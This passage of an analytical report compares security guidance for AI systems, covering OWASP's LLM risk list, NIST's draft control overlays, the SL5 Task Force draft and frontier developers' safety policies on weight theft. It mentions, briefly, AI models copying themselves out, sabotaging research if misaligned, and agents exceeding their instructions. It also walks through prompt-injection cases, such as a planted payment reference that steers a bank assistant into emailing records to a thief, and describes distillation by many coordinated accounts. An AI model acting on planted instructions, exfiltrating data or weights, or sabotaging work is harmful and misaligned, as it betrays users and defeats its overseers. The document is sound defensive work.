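OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean examples reach a public database. Advait Patel, a security engineer and the creator of another OWASP project, made a similar point to ReversingLabs, saying that practitioners voted based on what worries them, while the incident data shows what has caused harm.

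The explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overrating the risk. To distinguish the two, OWASP would have to compare well-defended applications with poorly defended ones, which it can't do from a count of published incidents. OWASP also advises builders to assume that an injection will eventually succeed, which gives some reason to doubt the explanation. If defences do keep the count low, it is probably more because they limit what a model can do after an injection than because they prevent injections from succeeding.

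The result for misinformation is harder to dismiss, because the practitioners ranked misinformation low and it kept turning up anyway. In Invicti's example, a model that checks code reports a serious but nonexistent flaw, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The same mistake could do more damage if the model had permission to change the live system.

RAND's experts estimated each attack's chance of success, whereas OWASP's voters chose which risks belonged at the top of a list. Those choices combine an attack's likelihood with the damage it does and the attention it deserves, so first place does not correspond to any probability. The ranking also omits how much an attack's success depends on who attempts it, which RAND's scores show matters heavily for attacks such as bribery. However, OWASP consulted far more people and checked their opinions against thousands of cases, while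 RAND had to rely mostly on its experts' memories of attacks on other kinds of company.

The incident data would be a poor guide to weight theft in any case, because public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software that other people use. If a spy copied files from a developer's private network, the theft would probably not appear there, even if the developer found out. The absence of model theft from the 2026 list is therefore very weak evidence that it is rare.

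### What the list asks of the bank

The top three entries are also the most important ones for the bank's assistant. The record thief can use prompt injection to get in, excessive agency makes the injection useful to the thief, and the result is sensitive information disclosure.

*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes a case from OWASP's 2026 text that closely resembles the payment reference in the earlier example. The attacker uses "text planted in a low-privilege but trusted channel", such as a support ticket, and the victim's model acts on it with access the attacker lacks. Anyone who can send the customer one cent can write a payment reference. The reference also stays in the transaction history, so the assistant may read the same instruction every time the customer asks about that week's payments.

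OWASP wrote in 2023 that no measure inside the model reliably prevents prompt injection. It asked builders to give the model its own credentials with as little access as possible, mark outside material as untrusted, and require approval before privileged actions such as sending email. In the 2026 edition, OWASP goes further, telling builders to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools it. For the bank, this might mean software that sends email only to the customer's address on file, whatever address the model supplies.

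Sensitive information can also leak without an attacker. A clerk might paste a customer's file into the assistant, or the bank might train a model on old conversations, and account details could later appear in an answer to someone else. The 2023 list called for removing sensitive data before it reaches the model and for strict policies on what users may enter. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition arranges its safeguards against disclosure in tiers so an organisation can add them gradually. The bank should also keep passwords out of the assistant's standing instructions. OWASP now advises builders to assume that users can discover everything in a model's hidden context.

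OWASP traces excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The bank could easily have all three. Its email tool might be able to write to anyone when it only needs to send statements to customers. The assistant might connect to the database through an account that can read and change every customer's records. It might freeze a card without asking. The bank can address these problems by removing functions the assistant does not need, giving it read-only access to the logged-in customer's records, and requiring confirmation before an important action. The database and the card system, not the model, should decide whether to allow each request. In OWASP's view, logs and rate limits only reduce the damage.

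OWASP warned that a compromised model may hide or change information before the user sees it, which makes confirmation a weaker safeguard than it seems. If the assistant writes its own request for approval, it could describe an email to the thief as a statement for the customer, so the bank's ordinary software should display the real recipient and contents. A customer in a hurry may still approve the request without reading it, so the limits in the database matter more.

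### No scale of attackers

The 2023 entry on model theft came closest to separating attackers by strength, but it put "malicious actors" and APTs in the same phrase and recommended the same nine safeguards against both. OWASP does grade other things, such as hidden context exposure, which it rates from informational to critical by how much harm a disclosure could lead to. But neither this scale nor the tiers for sensitive information corresponds to RAND's classes of attacker.

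The gap matters most for safeguards that an attacker can overcome with money. OWASP's measures against unbounded consumption include a quota on how many requests one source may make in a given time. Suppose a developer allows each account 10,000 requests a day, and a thief wants ten million answers to train an imitation. This would take 1,000 days with one account but only one day with 1,000 accounts. The quota would stop an amateur but barely delay a well-funded company or a state. A developer who had planned only for the amateur would still have followed OWASP's advice, as would one who had also looked for groups of accounts working together.

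This is less of a problem for a bank than for a developer. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the bank's records might ignore the assistant and attack the database directly, and the bank has to defend against that whether or not it uses AI.

A developer's cost of protecting a model depends mostly on the strength of the attacker it must stop. The 2025 entry calls for "strong access controls" on stored models, which could mean a hardware key for every employee or weights on a completely isolated network behind armed guards. RAND puts hardware keys at the bottom of its security scale and the guarded, isolated network at the top.

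## Two overlays on one NIST control catalogue

NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, avoids vague phrases like "strong access controls" by leaving blanks for each organisation to fill in. Its control on two-person approval, for example, begins "Enforce dual authorization for" and leaves the actions blank. A bank might specify large payments, and a frontier developer any copying of weights. An overlay can fill in these blanks for a whole class of systems.

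Groups in both traditions are now writing overlays on this catalogue. NIST is preparing a set mainly for organisations that use AI. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, published a draft overlay in March 2026 for developers that want to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Both start from the same numbered controls, so readers can compare them control by control, which is impossible with OWASP's Top 10 and RAND's lists of safeguards.

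### From catalogue to baseline

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) covers threats from foreign intelligence services as well as human error and natural disasters. A bank and a frontier developer can therefore both use the catalogue as intended. It sorts controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control, SC for system and communications protection, and SI for system and information integrity. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which makes a control stricter or more specific. For example, SC-7 protects a network's boundary, and SC-7(10) adds measures to prevent unauthorized transfer of data across it.

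Few organisations need every control. US federal agencies rate each system low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach could do, and start from a ready-made selection of controls, or baseline, for that rating. Moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. An overlay then modifies the baseline by adding, removing or rewording controls. Any interested community can write one (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*), so the Task Force did not need NIST's permission.

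### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST proposed its overlays in August 2025. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the idea came from feedback at a workshop on AI and cybersecurity. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026 but did not change documents it had already issued, so the project's only published control text still uses the old name and refers to AI.

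The project has five use cases, which NIST plans to cover in four reports after an introductory volume, IR 8605.

| Planned report | Use case | Subject | Control text on NIST's project page in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Models that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants | Eleven sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Assistants that summarise or analyse material for an organisation's staff | None |
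| IR 8605C | AI developers | A map from SP 800-53 to NIST's guidance for people who build models | None |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems (two use cases) | Systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision | None |

The bank's assistant does not fit neatly into any row. It generates text for customers, whereas Pillitteri and Vassilev describe assistants for internal users. Once it can freeze a card, it also needs the guidance on agents. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays, so the bank could use both reports, but neither has any text yet.

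The eleven sample controls come from an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. According to the outline, NIST writes an overlay by matching each attack in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls in SP 800-53. NIST also identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, but keeps them in the overlay. For example, five of the eleven samples are in the moderate baseline, and the outline still adapts them to AI. A security team should be able to see from the finished overlay what AI adds to its existing work.

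An overlay written this way could easily leave out an attack that the taxonomy covers poorly. Pillitteri and Vassilev's examples of threats to generative AI include prompt injection, poisoned data, leaked conversations and the compromise of connected resources, but not theft of the model. That omission is harmless for a bank that rents its model, but the same use case includes organisations that run a model on their own machines, where the weights could be stolen. The examples were only preliminary, so NIST may still add theft.

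Although NIST lists model weights among the components to protect, the January outline mentions only model artifacts, architectures and algorithms, never weights.

The outline also assumes that every AI system has a moderate rating and that its owner has already implemented the moderate baseline. This lets NIST focus on risks specific to AI, and the rating seems reasonable for a system that predicts when a pump will fail. A moderate rating is a poor fit for a frontier model if RAND is right that theft could harm people across the world, which is closer to the definition of high. The assumption is part of the introductory volume, so it would also apply to the overlay for developers unless NIST changes it. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and said it would revisit the question.

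The work is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the goal to between April and June 2026. In late October 2026, the project page listed nothing newer than the outline except the change of name. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

### What developers can use in the meantime

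For now, the best indication of what the developer overlay will contain is the list of documents it will draw on. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the overlay would connect SP 800-53 to two of them, SP 800-218A and AI 800-1. SP 800-218A describes secure software development for generative AI and identifies the parts of a model that most need protection. AI 800-1 covers the misuse of powerful models and discusses theft much more than anything in COSAiS does.

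NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of AI 800-1. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed, wrote it for developers whose models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) listed managing model theft among the first draft's objectives. In the second draft, the third of seven objectives is to protect the model from "unauthorized access (if necessary)". This includes stealing the weights or any other information that would let someone recreate the model, but not jailbreaking (using prompts to get a model past its limits), because a jailbreaker usually has permission to use the system.

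AI 800-1 recommends that developers consider which attackers, including insiders, might want the model and how skilled they are. It also recommends limiting the number of staff who can access the weights, requiring two people for sensitive actions, guarding against large outbound data transfers, and hiring teams to try to break in. It advises cloud providers, too, to protect the weights in proportion to the harm misuse could do.

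A stronger recommendation is that a developer should control the risk of theft before building any model that would be safe only while it stayed secret. If that risk later rises, the developer should adjust or halt the work until it has dealt with the problem. A developer that followed this advice could be unable to train its next model because of a weakness in its data centre.

The weakness of AI 800-1 is that it gives no way to tell when the risk is under control. It has no equivalent of RAND's five classes of attacker, so a developer could sincerely claim to follow it with either SL2 or SL4 security. To judge the chance of unauthorised access, it suggests looking at compliance with guidance such as SP 800-53, which the developer overlay would link back to AI 800-1. Neither document specifies how strong an attacker the developer should plan for, so somebody still has to decide that.

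AI 800-1 is also still a draft. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the SL5 Task Force, commented on it in March 2025. Its response, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, proposed specific additions on insider threats. Some of the people behind the SL5 draft were therefore already dealing with NIST on AI security a year before they published that draft.

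NIST's other AI documents are broader and help less against either thief. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to making AI trustworthy, and it covers security along with other qualities such as fairness, privacy and reliability. A companion profile for generative AI lists 12 risks, from false answers to environmental damage. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the list, which includes information security but does not treat model theft as a separate risk. The Cyber AI Profile covers securing AI, using it for defence, and resisting attackers who use it. The *Key Practices* that NIST published with two security agencies in October 2026 concern agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing.

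Kressel and colleagues wrote *SAFE-AI* at MITRE because NIST had not yet published security controls for AI. They matched threats from ATLAS to SP 800-53 controls, and NIST has since begun matching threats from its own taxonomy to the same catalogue. If an organisation trains a model on confidential records, such as a bank's customer files, *SAFE-AI* advises treating the model as equally sensitive.

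### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) with help from about 100 technical contributors and a separate group of senior figures. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO, a former Google DeepMind CISO, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. The thanks do not imply endorsement, but the draft had input from people who would have to implement it, whereas OWASP's 2023 list named no contributors from OpenAI or Anthropic.

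The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than to move now. A company cannot build a shielded data centre or get a new security feature into a chip in six months, so version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times. The complete overlay would start from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. An accompanying web tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, already uses that starting point and has optional additions for developers that distrust their construction firms or their own AI.

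Thiergart and colleagues chose the date based on what they expect AI to be doing by then. Their main example is a developer close to automating AI research entirely, which OpenAI has said it expects by 2028. They think such a developer would gain more from using its best model for research than from selling access to it, and could therefore disconnect the model from the internet. This assumption is the most likely to cause trouble, because a developer that still depended on customers for revenue would have to choose between that revenue and SL5.

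The draft covers more than RAND's levels do. It is meant to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and it covers research ideas, the data that goes into models and the answers that come out. It also treats a model that might try to copy itself as a kind of insider, but leaves specific safeguards against that to a later version.

#### Enclaves within an isolated network

The draft specifies two layers of isolation. The outer layer, the SL5 network, has no connection to any outside network. It can link several buildings, including offices, through two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Most research happens on this network, including experiments that AI models design and run.

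The weight enclaves are inside this network and contain the weights and the few systems that need to read them directly. Training, running the model and studying its internal workings take place in an enclave. Only tested and digitally signed code may run there, and researchers may not write and run code interactively. These rules would slow down interpretability researchers in particular, who often choose each experiment based on the result of the last.

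Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if attackers control the software and nobody notices them. Thiergart and colleagues do not set the limit, which they say should depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. RAND's allowance of 50 gigabytes a month, for example, is about 19 kilobytes a second, or roughly 5,000 tokens of uncompressed text a second. A thousand research agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce about ten times that much. The draft suggests sending out only a model's conclusions, which might solve the problem, or moving other systems into the enclave so that less data has to cross the boundary.

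Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need. Brown and colleagues achieved sixteenfold compression, which makes this less certain.

Larger transfers may leave on encrypted drives, with physical safeguards. RAND's monthly allowance for SL5, by contrast, also counts data that people carry out. The people who carry the drives and hold the keys would become obvious targets.

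Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Developers that train a model across several data centres might be unable to comply, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, carrying updates between sites on drives once a day.

Under the draft, a chip that runs the model should also keep its memory private even from its host computer, encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues judged that commercial products fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, relied on the main processor for some of their protection. Developers would need to request these features while a chip was still being designed, which is largely why the Task Force started with hardware and buildings.

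#### Rooms and people

For buildings, the Task Force borrowed from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle their most sensitive information. All equipment on the SL5 network must be in such rooms. They have soundproofed walls and normally no windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. People enter one at a time through two interlocking doors. Because computers give off radio signals that a skilled spy can interpret, both the rooms and the racks that hold the weights need shielding. The racks need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

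A government agency would normally inspect a room of this kind before approving it. Under the draft, the developer's own security chief or site manager does so. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives real assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the approver works for the company that wants to use the room.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which are separate from RAND's security levels. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. From SenL-3 up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and the developer interviews them and their referees. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights, who accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

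Two details need more work. The developer rescreens SenL-5 staff, the weight custodians, every 13 months, whereas RAND wanted a thorough screening every six months at SL3 for anyone with access to weights. Closer monitoring between screenings may make up for the difference. The rule on entry is a bigger problem. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Every workstation on the SL5 network is in one of those rooms, so, read literally, the rule would prevent an ordinary researcher from working without a custodian present. The developer would have to appoint many custodians, which would defeat the purpose of restricting the role to a few people.

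The Task Force doubts that a private company can vet people well enough. A company cannot lawfully search everything a government can, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the best private approximation of government clearance, and suggest that developers may need classified contracts or new legislation.

### The same controls, side by side

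The SL5 draft has text for about 40 controls and the COSIS outline for eleven, but only SC-7(10) has text in both. The wording is a better guide to how far the finished overlays will differ than this small overlap, which shows little because NIST chose its eleven controls as illustrations and the Task Force chose measures that take years to prepare.

| Control | COSIS outline for predictive AI | SL5 draft |
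|---|---|---|
| SI-3, malicious code | A candidate for inclusion, with no text yet | Poisoned data, jailbreak attempts and other inputs designed to mislead a model count as malicious code |
| SI-3(8), unauthorised commands | Check incoming data for system commands | No text |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Stop users from extracting information about the model or its training data | Limit by hardware how fast anything can leave an enclave |
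| AC-6, least privilege | Give each person, service and AI agent the minimum access it needs | No text |
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | No text | Require two people, including a weight custodian, for operations on weights |

SI-3 was written with viruses in mind. It requires an organisation to scan what enters and leaves its systems, block or quarantine anything malicious, alert someone and deal with false alarms. The Task Force counts poisoned data and jailbreak attempts as malicious code, which extends all these duties to AI and gives them to a team that already knows how to carry them out. NIST seems to be taking a similar approach, since Pillitteri and Vassilev list SI-3 among the possible defences against a poisoned model.

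The comparison with viruses has limits. A company can stop most malicious programs without recognising them by allowing only approved programs to run, as the SL5 draft does inside the enclaves. But nobody can draw up a list of approved sentences, because a model must be able to read new text to be useful. The harmful payment reference in the bank example is ordinary language, so the scanner would have to predict what the text might make a model do.

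The draft therefore requires all outside data to stay in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people examine what the screening flags. If a developer screens a billion documents for training and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, people would have a million harmless documents to read. Thiergart and colleagues allow reviewers to check a sample instead. They also admit that the best available detection is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", which is a serious gap in a standard meant to resist the world's most sophisticated adversaries.

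The enclave limits the damage when screening fails. A model that follows a planted instruction still cannot send out its own weights faster than the hardware limit allows. This approach is close to OWASP's advice to assume that an injection will succeed and build the surrounding system accordingly. The enclave protects integrity less well, because a poisoned model could spoil months of research with a few wrong numbers, which would fit easily within the limit.

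COSIS has no text on SI-3 itself. For SI-3(8), NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form. This check makes sense for predictive AI, which does not take instructions from a sensor reading. It would be much weaker for the bank's assistant, because a language model, unlike a database, cannot reliably separate data from instructions. The bank will need different advice from the generative overlay.

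SC-7(10) shows the two kinds of theft most clearly. In the general catalogue, it calls for an organisation to prevent information from leaving improperly and to test whether it can do so. NIST applies this to someone who asks a deployed model questions that reveal its training data or how it works. The outline recommends testing for such attacks, more often where the data is sensitive. NIST assumes that the impact may be lower during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be enough to prevent exfiltration.

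Thiergart and colleagues assume almost the opposite. They worry about someone copying the weights from inside, and they keep training in the enclave because ordinary methods might fail. Limiting outbound data would do little for the bank, since one customer's account history is tiny, and testing the model with adversarial prompts would not stop an engineer from copying the weights to a drive. An organisation could therefore comply with SC-7(10) under one overlay and remain exposed to the attacker the other is designed to stop.

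NIST limits what each person or program can do alone. Its guidance on AC-6, the least-privilege control, applies explicitly to AI agents and suggests giving training, monitoring and the running model separate identities so that none can use another's access. The SL5 draft uses AC-3(2) to require a second person's approval, which is practical for moving a set of weights, because that happens rarely, but impractical for thousands of routine questions about card payments. A developer needs both least privilege and two-person approval, and would presumably get the former from the Impact Level 6 controls beneath the SL5 overlay.

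Applying the two overlays together would still leave a gap. The SL5 network has no outside connections, so a model on it cannot answer the bank's customers. The developer would have to serve the bank from a model kept elsewhere, under weaker protection. NIST's overlay for developers should cover that model's weights, but NIST has not yet published any of the overlay's text.

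## Developers' safety policies and the security they promise

Until NIST publishes its overlay for developers, each frontier developer decides for itself how well to protect the model that answers the bank's customers. The main public record of that decision is the developer's safety policy, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards the developer will apply.

Most of these policies contain if-then commitments. The developer describes a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, tests its models for it, and promises particular safeguards for any model that has it. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces an example from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in which the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a model that crossed it,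 Anthropic required one set of safeguards against misuse and another against theft of the weights by non-state attackers.

Neither set of safeguards is enough on its own. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and a customer may get the model to answer those questions through the API even if the weights are perfectly secure.

The weak point of an if-then commitment is often the condition that triggers it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) predicts that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or otherwise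 ignore the result, but expects developers to act on obvious danger even when no threshold requires it. If both predictions are right, a policy indicates what its developer worries about more reliably than it indicates when the promised security will arrive.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table lists the parts that concern security. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards.

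| What the model can do | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
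| Sabotage important work, if it is misaligned (has goals its developer did not intend) | Publish its assessment of the risk and its monitoring | Limits on what AI can do inside the company, and monitoring of it |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

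RAND's levels appear only in the right-hand column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Even some of the plans in the middle column are not firm. The security research comes from a separate roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public goals, not hard commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the goal of launching these research projects, which is progress but does not in itself make the weights harder to steal.

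Anthropic justifies the split by arguing that the danger to the public depends on every developer. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, one guarded at SL4 and the other at SL2. A foreign state would steal from the second, and the first company's spending would have done little to protect the public. If a careful company stopped work until it could afford SL4, a careless one would move ahead and set the standard.

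This argument holds for two companies with similar models, but it fails when one is clearly ahead, because a thief who wants the best model can then steal it only from that company. Anthropic's policy addresses this case. If the company has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But the policy defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automating AI research, so a lead in a model that could design new pathogens would not trigger the promise. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in the lead.

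For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that theft would not help even teams backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe, and suggests that this would likely mean SL4. But such a model would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations for which RAND reserved SL5. SL4 would be enough only if the most capable states had agreed to the kind of safety regime Anthropic hopes for, in which case, under the policy, developers would no longer need to treat them as threats.

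Feasibility also played a part. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *responsible scaling policy v3*, says the company cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. RAND's 2024 judgement was somewhat narrower because it concerned the most capable attackers. But RAND also doubted that any standard cloud service could meet SL4, so a developer that promised SL4 for a model on sale to the public might not have been able to buy that level of security.

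### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale more directly. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended security generally aligned with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders, so the framework did not recommend protection against either for a model that could help build a biological weapon. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind made its own adoption of these levels partly dependent on what other developers do. Its actual security may be well above the recommended levels, since a policy of this kind sets a minimum.

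The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The earlier deadline matters because thieves can steal a model before its release. OpenAI describes the security it expects by listing practices, such as restricting access and layering defences, rather than using RAND's levels, so its promise is hard to compare with the other two.

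The thresholds sometimes affect what a company sells. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The same article describes Model 2, which Anthropic uses heavily for its own work and has no plans to release. Outsiders cannot misuse Model 2 through an API, so their main way to get it is theft. OWASP's Top 10 guidance on protecting an application's users is irrelevant to such a model, and the security of the weights matters more.

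### ASL-3 is not SL3

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easy to confuse, but they cover different attackers. SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. ASL-3 security is meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 promise explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. That month it also applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A researcher with legitimate access to the weights, whom RAND would place in OC3, may well count as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic could therefore keep its ASL-3 promise and still fall short of SL3.

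Anthropic argued that the relevant danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any subject, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model, so in its view they barely changed the risk. The comparison of likelihoods is fair, but it leaves out what happens afterwards. A developer can block a jailbreak once it discovers it, but nobody can recall weights that a disgruntled employee has posted online. A single theft could also put the model in the hands of as many people as Anthropic was worried about.

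Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more explicit than the policy. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report's appendix on weight security puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, including itself, can stop such attackers.

The appendix lists ten controls. Five restrict who can reach the weights, and from where: approval by two people, hardware security keys, authorised devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. Four restrict software and data: a list of approved programs, a segmented network, limits on where cloud storage may be located, and limits on outgoing bandwidth. The tenth is central monitoring for unusual activity.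 The ten controls resemble RAND's safeguards at several levels, ranging from hardware keys at the bottom of the scale to the output limits that its experts argued about.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, then redacted the caveats and did not say which six they applied to. Hiding weaknesses from thieves is reasonable, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether each limitation is a minor exception or a large gap.

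Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, because it keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies and it thinks AI helps attackers faster than defences mature. It also says that better application security makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive, because stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to misuse or imitate a model through the API.

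### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not verify the story. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explained that the danger was theft of the models, not a leak of users' conversations.

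Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen considers that level well below what it would take to stop China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists Rosen's proposed remedies, which are close to the measures in RAND's higher levels: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Rosen accepts that these could slow model development, and wants the government to help with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

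Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), put more of the responsibility on the companies. She saw a mismatch between the risks they describe and what they spend on security, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The two positions are reasonably compatible, since a company can pay for guards and isolated networks but doesn't have access to an intelligence agency's files on the people trying to break in.

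Two days earlier, the NSA had warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to the encryption that protects banks, communications and government secrets. A state that stole the right model might be able to repeat those discoveries or find them written down on the same network.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments. According to Faisal, the company replied that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

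The objection has some merit. RAND's own method for the higher levels includes attacking each layer of defence separately, which nobody can do from outside. An assessor without access has to rely on published documents, interviews and whatever former employees will say. But the lack of access could make the rating either too low, if RAND missed safeguards that Anthropic keeps secret, or too high, if it accepted a description of a control without knowing about one of the redacted caveats.

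The objection also does not change the main finding. The practical question for governments is whether a capable state could steal the weights, and Anthropic agrees with the reviewers in its own risk report that one could. They still disagree about whether the company is at SL3 or slightly below it. The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner. It consists of the newspaper's two sources and Rosen's assessment, and the coverage includes no comparable admission from the company.

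A few days before the story appeared, Anthropic had shown that it would accept some delay for security. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was holding back its next model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. The stated purpose was to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which is not necessarily the same as protecting the weights.

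### What it takes to claim a level

A system's level on RAND's scale depends on which attackers it can likely stop, not on how many of the listed safeguards it has. A company with nine-tenths of the SL3 safeguards could be close to SL3, or an attacker could get in through the gap left by the missing tenth. The phrase "just below" in "at or just below SL3" is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker would succeed.

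EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating concerns the companies, not their models. A frontier developer may keep copies of its weights with several cloud providers. If it guards its own network at SL3 but one provider manages only SL2, the weights are protected only at SL2, because a thief can steal them from that provider. The rating can also change without anyone making a mistake, because a new data centre or a few hundred new employees may give attackers a route that did not exist at the last test.

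In ordinary corporate security, accredited firms certify companies against ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic said that a council of executives would follow an approach aligned with ISO 27001. It also planned to draw on SLSA, a framework for showing where a piece of software came from and that nobody has tampered with it. General corporate standards thus have a place in a frontier developer's defences, but an ISO 27001 certificate shows only that a company identifies and manages its risks systematically, not that it could hold off a crime syndicate, let alone a state.

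No accredited firm issues SL3 ratings, so a developer that wants a credible one would have to invite skilled outsiders to attack every system that holds the weights, let them publish the results, and repeat the exercise regularly. It would also need to say which copies of the weights the rating covers and which of RAND's safeguards it had replaced.

Anthropic's current arrangements for outside review fall some way short of this. It commissions a yearly third-party review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review doesn't cover how well the safeguards work. Its policy requires outside reviewers for a risk report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may also request a review. According to thezvi, it had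 not done so for the August report.

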